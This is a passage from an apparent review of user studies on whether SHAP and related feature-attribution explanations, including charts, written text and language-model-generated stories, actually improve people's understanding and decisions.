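*The explanation dialogues* examined whether explanations such as SHAP charts would meet the requirements of European data-protection law, which gives people rights when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. The researchers contacted about thirty legal experts. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers also held six interviews. The questionnaire asked the experts to imagine that they were a bank's legal adviser and to judge explanations that the bank would send to ordinary customers who had been refused loans. All nine saw a global SHAP chart, and eight saw local ones.

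Their opinions of the local charts ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me", and two experts thought the charts might be misleading. The charts may have been harder to read because each explanation had two plots, one for each of the model's two classes. Whatever raises the probability of one class lowers that of the other by the same amount, so the second plot repeats the first with the signs reversed.

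One expert suspected that the global chart was misleading because moving money from a savings account to a current account wouldn't improve anyone's chances of a loan. The expert may well be right about loans, but the chart can't show what a transfer would do. The expert inferred from the chart that a transfer would help, recognised that this was implausible, and blamed the chart.

The experts also wanted a legal justification, which contributions don't provide. A chart can show that a customer's account balance raised their predicted risk, but not whether the bank was entitled to hold the balance against them. One expert couldn't see how to "build up a coherent argument solely on this explanation". A lawyer can therefore read every bar correctly and still find the explanation inadequate. Since the questionnaire had no comprehension test, it is often unclear whether an expert was criticising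 the chart's design, its content, or both.

### Technical quality and what people find clear

Developers often compare explanations by calculation, without asking any readers. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether explanations that do well on these measures are also more useful to people. They compared eight definitions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in unknown features, on five technical measures:

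- Deletion: how quickly the model becomes uncertain when the features that the explanation ranks highest are removed.
- Insertion: how quickly the model becomes certain again when those features are put back.
- Sensitivity: how much the contributions move when the case changes slightly (less is better).
- Sparsity: how far the contributions are concentrated on a few features.
- Contrastivity: how much the contributions differ between similar cases that get different predictions.

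The 37 participants then completed 3,735 reviews of cases about pregnancy risks, incomes, two kinds of loan and real card payments. They decided whether each case was a risk, rated their confidence, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The table shows odds ratios, where a number above 1 means higher odds. Accuracy and confidence are relative to reviews without an explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation.

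| How the calculation fills in unknown features | Technical measures on which it came first | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With zero | Deletion | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| With the average value | – | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| With every possible value equally often | Sensitivity | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| With values from real cases, keeping each case's values together | – | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
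| With values from real cases, drawing each feature separately | – | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| With values from cases that resemble this one | – | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| With values from altered cases that get a different prediction | – | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| With values from cases whose scores are in a chosen range | Insertion, sparsity, contrastivity | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

The three definitions that ranked first on at least one technical measure were the three that people found most confusing. Eight definitions are too few to show that technical quality makes explanations worse for readers, but a separate analysis of individual cases also found no technical measure associated with greater clarity or confidence.

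The two might not match for several good reasons. Deletion and insertion test whether the contributions reflect the model's behaviour, which a reader can't see. The interface showed only the four largest contributions, which hid much of the difference between concentrated and spread-out explanations. Filling in zeros may have confused people because it can compare a real person with an impossible one, such as somebody aged zero. People may also have called a chart clear when it showed what they expected, as the heart specialists may have done.

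No definition reliably changed accuracy. The most favorable of the eight estimates was an odds ratio of 1.19, with a margin of error from about 0.8 to 1.7. Someone who would get 80 percent of decisions right without an explanation could therefore get anywhere from 77 to 87 percent right with one. A particular definition might still have a useful benefit, but the estimates fall on both sides of 1 and don't show a general improvement.

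The study is also weak evidence about people who know the field but not the method. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and 25 already knew about Shapley explanations. The professionals typically decided about 12 percent faster than the others, with no clear difference in accuracy. But many of the cases concerned pregnancies or loans, where experience with fraud would help little.

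Research on medical images shows a similar gap between opinions and decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies and found that explanations marking the influential parts of an image often improved clinicians' opinions of the system but had a less clear effect on their decisions.

### Students checking alerts

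*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* found in 2019 that SHAP could change how people reasoned without clearly improving their decisions. An alert is a case the model has flagged, and a person must decide whether the model is right. In the first experiment, 102 students on an introductory machine-learning course checked predictions that ten people earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw each case first without SHAP values and then with them. Their accuracy was 59 percent without SHAP and 61 percent with it, and a statistical test indicated that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points.

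The students may have been reluctant to change an answer they had just given, which would hide some of the benefit. The second experiment avoided this problem by showing participants each case only once, with or without SHAP. Its 57 participants, mostly graduate students, checked predictions about school pupils' mathematics results. SHAP multiplied the odds of a correct answer by an estimated 1.13, but the margin of error ran from about 0.5 to 2.6, so this experiment alone could have missed a large benefit or harm.

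The explanations did affect what people thought about. For one pupil, 2 of 20 participants without SHAP mentioned absences from school, compared with 11 of 29 who saw the SHAP values. In the first experiment, students discussed the cases in groups afterwards. They treated an explanation that made sense as evidence that the prediction was right, and mentally adjusted the model's score when the explanation didn't make sense. One group thought a score was too low because a capital gain had lowered it, when they expected a gain to raise it. These students had read the sign correctly and used what they knew about the world, but they could still have been wrong to correct the model, which may have learned that people with small capital gains tend to have lower incomes.

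### Why understanding and good decisions can come apart

Suppose a nurse normally follows a model's yes-or-no predictions but overrules it when the explanation looks suspicious. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $q$ the share of its wrong predictions that have a suspicious explanation, and $r$ the share of its right predictions that do. Overruling the model changes the nurse's accuracy by

$$(1-a)q-ar$$

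Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its explanations look suspicious in 10 of the 20 wrong cases and 10 of the 80 right ones. A nurse who overrides the model whenever an explanation looks suspicious corrects ten mistakes and makes ten new ones, so accuracy stays at 80 percent even if the nurse understood every chart perfectly. Accuracy would improve only if explanations looked suspicious more than four times as often for wrong predictions as for right ones. With a model that is right 95 percent of the time, they would have to look suspicious more than 19 times as often. A more accurate model is therefore harder to improve on by judging whether its explanations are plausible.

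The chart may also lack the information that matters. A fraud analyst who knows that a customer is on holiday has a good reason to approve an unusual payment, but if the model has no feature for holidays, the contributions can't show that reason. In other cases, people may already get most of what they need from the model's score. The students who checked incomes relied on the score more than on anything except the person's own details.

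Decisions can also improve when people don't understand the explanation. Suppose a clerk gets 70 percent of cases right and the model gets 85 percent. If the clerk follows the model every time because its chart looks impressive, the clerk's accuracy rises by 15 percentage points, even if they never read a single bar. But the clerk will also repeat all of the model's mistakes, including those they would once have caught. A chart can also help people who only notice a long bar and look again at the feature beside it, as happened with the pupil's absences.

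Studies of decisions should therefore report separately how often people accept the model's right and wrong predictions, with and without an explanation. Researchers could also test whether professionals read the chart or rely on what they already know. They could train a model on altered data, so that a healthy blood value raises the predicted risk, then show doctors the chart and ask whether that value raised or lowered the prediction. Doctors who read the chart would say "raised", while those who answered from medical knowledge would say "lowered". The researchers could also ask how clear the chart was. If doctors read it as accurately as an ordinary chart but rated it less clear, part of what they mean by "clear" is that a chart matches what they already believe.

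## Whether text, stories and added context help

People may misread a Shapley plot because the drawing confuses them or because they don't understand the contributions it shows. If the drawing is the problem, a bank could write out the same contributions in sentences. But better wording won't be enough for people who don't understand the contributions themselves, and the bank may need to explain something else, such as what would happen if the applicant's income rose.

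### Separating content from format

Comparing a SHAP chart with a written explanation from some other method can't settle this, because both the content and the format have changed. Researchers need to vary them separately. Take the toy model's patient with a fever and a cough, compared with a healthy person. SHAP gives each symptom 40 points. A simpler method called Occlusion-1 measures how far the prediction would fall if one feature took its healthy value and everything else stayed the same. It gives each symptom 80 points. Either result can appear as a chart or as text:

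| | Chart | Text |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Two bars of 40 | "Fever and cough each account for 40 of the 80 points." |
| Occlusion-1 | Two bars of 80 | "Without the fever, or without the cough, the risk would be 80 points lower." |

The content matters if people understand one method's explanations better in both formats, and the format matters if they understand one format better with both methods. Text might also help with one method but not the other, which researchers can see only if they test all four combinations of method and format.

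### A cancer risk in charts and sentences

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested three of the four in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*. They used QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's cancer risk, and wrote descriptions of fictional patients who might have stomach or gullet cancer. Both methods compared the patient with a healthy 40-year-old of the same sex, and each explanation covered the six features with the largest effects.

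One patient was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, a poor appetite and trouble swallowing. QCancer put her risk at 31.9 percent. According to the Occlusion-1 text, her trouble swallowing had raised it by 30.8 percentage points, her age by 28.7 and her indigestion by 22.1. All six figures add up to 108 points, more than three times her risk. The sum is this large because her risk factors reinforce one another, as the fever and cough do, so taking away any one would remove much of the risk. Occlusion-1 directly shows what would happen without a symptom, but it lacks additivity, so its figures will puzzle a reader who takes them for shares of the total.

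The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students at British universities. Everyone saw SHAP charts for two patients. For two other patients, half of them saw Occlusion-1 charts and half saw Occlusion-1 text. They rated how well they understood each explanation from 0 to 10:

| | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
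| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

The public rated the two charts nearly the same, while text raised their rating of Occlusion-1 by about a point. Among the students, text did not change the rating of Occlusion-1. The only gain came with the change of method, and it was too uncertain to rule out chance.

Rago and colleagues conclude that format often matters more than content. The public's ratings support this, but the students' do not. The evidence for format among the students is that Occlusion-1 text beat the SHAP chart by a statistically significant 0.67 points, while the Occlusion-1 chart's 0.51-point lead was not significant. But those margins are almost the same size. The students' trust ratings lean the other way, since they trusted the Occlusion-1 chart significantly more than the SHAP chart and the text only slightly more.

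The researchers also tested understanding. Asked to name the most important feature, 72 percent of the public and 86 percent of the students got at least three out of four right. On a new page, participants then chose among four definitions of the percentages they had just seen, so guessing would give 25 percent. Converted from the published odds, the success rates for a typical member of the public were about 32 percent with SHAP and 24 percent with Occlusion-1. For a typical student, they were about 24 percent with SHAP and 39 percent with Occlusion-1. Only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was reliably above chance, and neither group did significantly better with one method than with the other.

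These low scores may overstate the confusion about SHAP. One of the wrong answers described a percentage as "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature". That is nearly correct for SHAP, whose contributions add up to the difference between this patient's risk and a healthy person's. Somebody who chose it may have understood that the contributions add up. The right answer referred to "different configurations of values for other features", which describes the calculation, and a patient can use a chart without knowing that.

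Rago and colleagues report that the public felt they understood the text better than the charts. But they pooled the charts and the text when they analysed the definitions, since the right answer was the same for both, so the study doesn't answer the main question of whether the text helped anyone choose the right definition.

They also left out SHAP in text form because they thought no manageable text could represent it fairly. This seems too pessimistic, since the SHAP sentence in the first table is short and accurate. Neither that sentence nor a chart explains why each symptom gets 40 points.

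### An insurance price on cards

Designers can also add to a chart instead of replacing it. *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) tested this in an earlier controlled study, using a car-insurance price. Participants advised a fictional customer, Marianne, who was 43 and shared the car with her 21-year-old daughter. Each feature had its own card showing an icon, Marianne's value and the SHAP contribution, in green if it lowered the price or red if it raised it.

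The researchers made four versions of the page. One had only the cards. Another added context: an introduction to how the system set prices and how to read the cards, a sentence from an insurance expert on why each feature mattered, and a card explaining that the price did not depend on gender. A third let people explore by sorting the cards and looking up prices for other values of a feature. The fourth had both additions.

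Eighty people aged 18 to 35, with little knowledge of AI or insurance, each used one version in a supervised laboratory. They answered "true", "false" or "I don't know" to 22 statements, then rated their satisfaction.

| Version | Correct answers out of 22 | Satisfaction, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cards only | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| Cards with context | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| Cards with exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
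| Cards with both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Across the versions, people who had context averaged 15.49 correct answers and the others 14.34. Tossing a coin for every statement would give 11 on average. The difference between the groups just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), and the data are compatible with anything from no benefit to a little over two extra correct answers. Context raised satisfaction from 3.96 to 4.68, a clearly significant difference.

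Adding context had an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations on the test and 0.9 on satisfaction. A study with 40 people on each side of the comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 or more, so the test result is not evidence that context fails to help people understand. The results do suggest that context improves people's opinion of an explanation more than their answers about it.

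Part of the gain in correct answers may have come from answers contained in the added text. Some of the statements concerned which features affected the price, and the added card answered that question for gender. Such a fact informs people but doesn't make them better at reading contributions. The published scores don't separate the types of statement, so it is unclear where the extra correct answers came from.

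The test may also have understated how much exploration helped. People who explored could see that a price of €187 would be €144 for a Citroën Saxo and €237 for a Mercedes, which is useful to somebody choosing a car. But the three types of statement in the test covered which features mattered, in which direction they had moved Marianne's price, and whether their effect would differ for another person. None covered what she would pay for a different car. Bove and colleagues note that Cheng and others found the reverse pattern in 2019, when an interactive display improved tested understanding without raising satisfaction.

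Nine more people took part, but the researchers excluded them because they never touched the interface before answering. That makes sense in a study of what the interface can do. An insurer should expect some customers to behave the same way, and those customers won't see extra material that they have to click on.

### Text, graphs and picking out features

An online experiment with 280 people varied both the content and the format of explanations. The researchers tested participants' understanding and also asked how well they thought they understood. Half of the participants estimated other people's risk of obesity, and the other half estimated the risk that people would reoffend. They then saw an AI model's prediction and could change their estimate. For each topic, one group of 20 got no explanation. Each of the other six groups of 20 got a list of the most influential features, a counterfactual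 explanation or an if-then rule, shown as either a graph or text.

To test understanding, the researchers asked participants to pick the features that had mattered most to the model. They counted how many of the explanation's features each person picked, and how many of that person's picks were in the explanation. Participants had trouble even with this simple task. When they saw a list of influential features, typically only a little over half of their picks were on it. Some may have distrusted the explanation and picked the features they thought ought to matter.

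For obesity, people given the list or the rule found more of the right features when it was shown as text rather than as a graph, but people given the counterfactual explanation found fewer. Format made no clear difference for reoffending. The obesity result needs repeating because each group had only 20 people and the study compared several outcomes.

Although text improved some test results in this experiment, people did not feel they understood better with text than with graphs, or the reverse. How well they felt they understood also did not correlate with how well they picked out the features. When people's first estimate of obesity had differed from the model's, graphs rather than text made them more confident in their final answer.

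### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a separate text for every customer in seconds, which used to be impractical. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes software that sends a SHAP plot and its numbers to an OpenAI model. The developer can add plain names and descriptions for the features, the purpose of the prediction, and the reader's language and level of expertise.

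Five laypeople and two doctors rated explanations of a model that predicts liver disease. On a scale from 1 to 5, the laypeople's average was 1.55 for the plot alone, 2.64 with text from a simple prompt and 3.28 with text from the new software. The doctors' averages were 3.25, 3.90 and 4.20. The doctors also said they preferred short explanations. Nobody was tested on the plots, so the ratings measure only the opinions of seven people. The laypeople gave the new text its lowest mark, 2.6, for relevance to their own knowledge and background, which the added context was meant to improve.

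The text can also be wrong. During development, ChatGPT sometimes confused the symbols for the baseline and the prediction. Someone who relied on its text could have mistaken the average patient's risk for their own. To prevent this, Dwiyanti and colleagues defined the symbols in the prompt.

Their printed example avoids that mistake but adds information that isn't in the plot. The patient's level of ALT, a liver enzyme, has a contribution of −0.03. According to the text, this level "might be in a safer range", but the plot doesn't show that. The text also mentions alcohol as a possible reason for a high level of another enzyme. This is medically reasonable, but it comes from the language model's general knowledge and not from the model that made the prediction, and a patient can't tell which statements come from which model.

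Chao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning*, use a fixed three-part pattern for stories about Boston house prices, to keep language models closer to the facts. The "and" part gives the prediction and the reader's question, the "but" part presents the SHAP contributions, and the "therefore" part lists the three most important features and ends with a conclusion written by the language model. The stories include SHAP plots, so the study compares plots with a story to plots without one.

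The researchers collected 379 valid questionnaires from non-experts, who rated both versions. About half of the questionnaires were about why the model had not predicted something else, and the rest were about what would happen if certain features changed. In these two groups, 76.1 and 74.3 percent agreed that the stories were easy to understand, compared with 66.0 and 66.5 percent for the plots alone. The average ratings were much closer, at about 3.9 out of 5 for the stories and 3.7 for the plots alone. Here too, the researchers asked only for opinions and did not test anyone's understanding.

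A test would have been worthwhile, because one of the stories seems to contain a false statement. In the paper's example, the number of rooms contributes −1.77 to the predicted price, the share of poorer residents +1.02 and the number of pupils per teacher +0.75, all in thousands of dollars. The number of rooms therefore lowers the price, and the three contributions sum to zero, so together they explain none of the difference from the average. Yet one language model generated the conclusion that the price was above average "due to significant contributions from rm, lstat, and ptratio", the dataset's abbreviations for these features. The model that Chao and colleagues chose for their printed stories generated nearly the same conclusion. If both concern the same house, as the matching features suggest, they are wrong.

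Today's language models would probably make fewer such mistakes, and a program could check each sentence against the signs of the contributions. But ratings wouldn't reveal the mistakes, because a false sentence can be as clear and coherent as a true one, and a reader who trusts the sentence has little reason to check it against the plot.

### Features that people recognise

Some explanations fail because readers don't know what the features mean. Suppose a model predicts whether someone smokes, and the longest bar in the plot belongs to "Gtp". A reader can see that Gtp raised the prediction more than any other feature, and could correctly answer questions about ranking and sign. But unless they know that Gtp is a liver enzyme, they can't judge whether the value is unusual or might be a typing error, or whether Gtp has any sensible connection with smoking. Bar, waterfall and force plots all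 have this problem, and so does a written sentence unless it explains the term.

In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) used people's understanding of features to help choose which ones to train a model on. They asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one on smoking and one on customers who leave a telephone company. For each dataset, they then built one model with the five most informative features and another with the five that people understood best from a slightly longer list of informative features.

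For smoking, the second model replaced Gtp and serum creatinine, a measure of kidney function, with age and weight. This barely changed balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for smokers and non-smokers, which was 75.5 percent with the familiar features and 75.4 percent with the most informative ones. For the telephone customers, it was about 75 percent with both sets. Using only five features may have reduced accuracy more, since models with all 24 features in the smoking data averaged 83 percent. However, the researchers had set up those models somewhat differently, so the missing features may not explain the whole gap.

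The researchers turned the SHAP contributions into sentences, for example that a customer would probably leave because of a month-to-month contract and above-average charges. In one part of the evaluation, 59 people rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. Explanations with familiar features scored 1.0 points higher for the telephone customers and 0.1 points higher for smoking. Neither difference was significant. In the other part, 60 people saw pairs of explanations and chose the one they understood better. Their estimated chance of choosing the one with familiar features was 64.5 percent for the telephone customers and about 71.5 percent for smoking.

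The two results are compatible, because direct comparisons can pick up small differences that separate ratings miss. But both measure perceived understanding. Rossberg and colleagues did not test comprehension and suggest that future studies should.

Tests of understanding may well give different results, because people can use common sense to fill gaps in an explanation far more easily when the feature is weight than when it is Gtp. Familiar features let people question a model's reasoning, but they also make it more tempting to draw unsupported conclusions.

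Choosing different features also changes the model, so a hospital that needs to explain its existing model can't use this remedy. The hospital can still add a definition and a normal range beside each unfamiliar feature name, as the nurse who saw the heart-failure chart requested.

### Confidence and comprehension

Smooth prose might make people feel well informed without teaching them much, and several results fit this suspicion. In the insurance study, added context raised satisfaction about twice as much as test scores. In the cancer study, the public gave the text the highest ratings for understanding but chose the right definitions at close to chance rates. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* also found that AI-written text raised perceived understanding and trust.

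These results don't show that text makes people overconfident. Satisfaction isn't confidence, the cancer study doesn't give separate test results for charts and text, and people may have felt they understood more because they did. In the obesity experiment, text improved some of the test results and the graphs raised confidence. The chatbot's replies were also text, and they clearly improved people's answers. They explained what a SHAP chart couldn't show, whereas the liver and house-price texts mostly restated the bars and added an interpretation. The content of the text probably matters more than its presence.

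Researchers could measure overconfidence directly by asking participants, after each question, to estimate the probability that their answer was right. Overconfidence is their average estimate minus the share of questions they got right. If people who see only a plot expect to get 60 percent right and get 50, they are overconfident by 10 points. If adding text raises these figures to 75 and 55 percent, it has improved their understanding but doubled their overconfidence to 20 points.

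One group in such an experiment should get text with a deliberate mistake, such as a statement that the number of rooms raised a price when the bar for that feature shows a decrease. If people in this group answer in line with the text and feel as confident as those who read an accurate version, they are relying on the text instead of using it to understand the plot.
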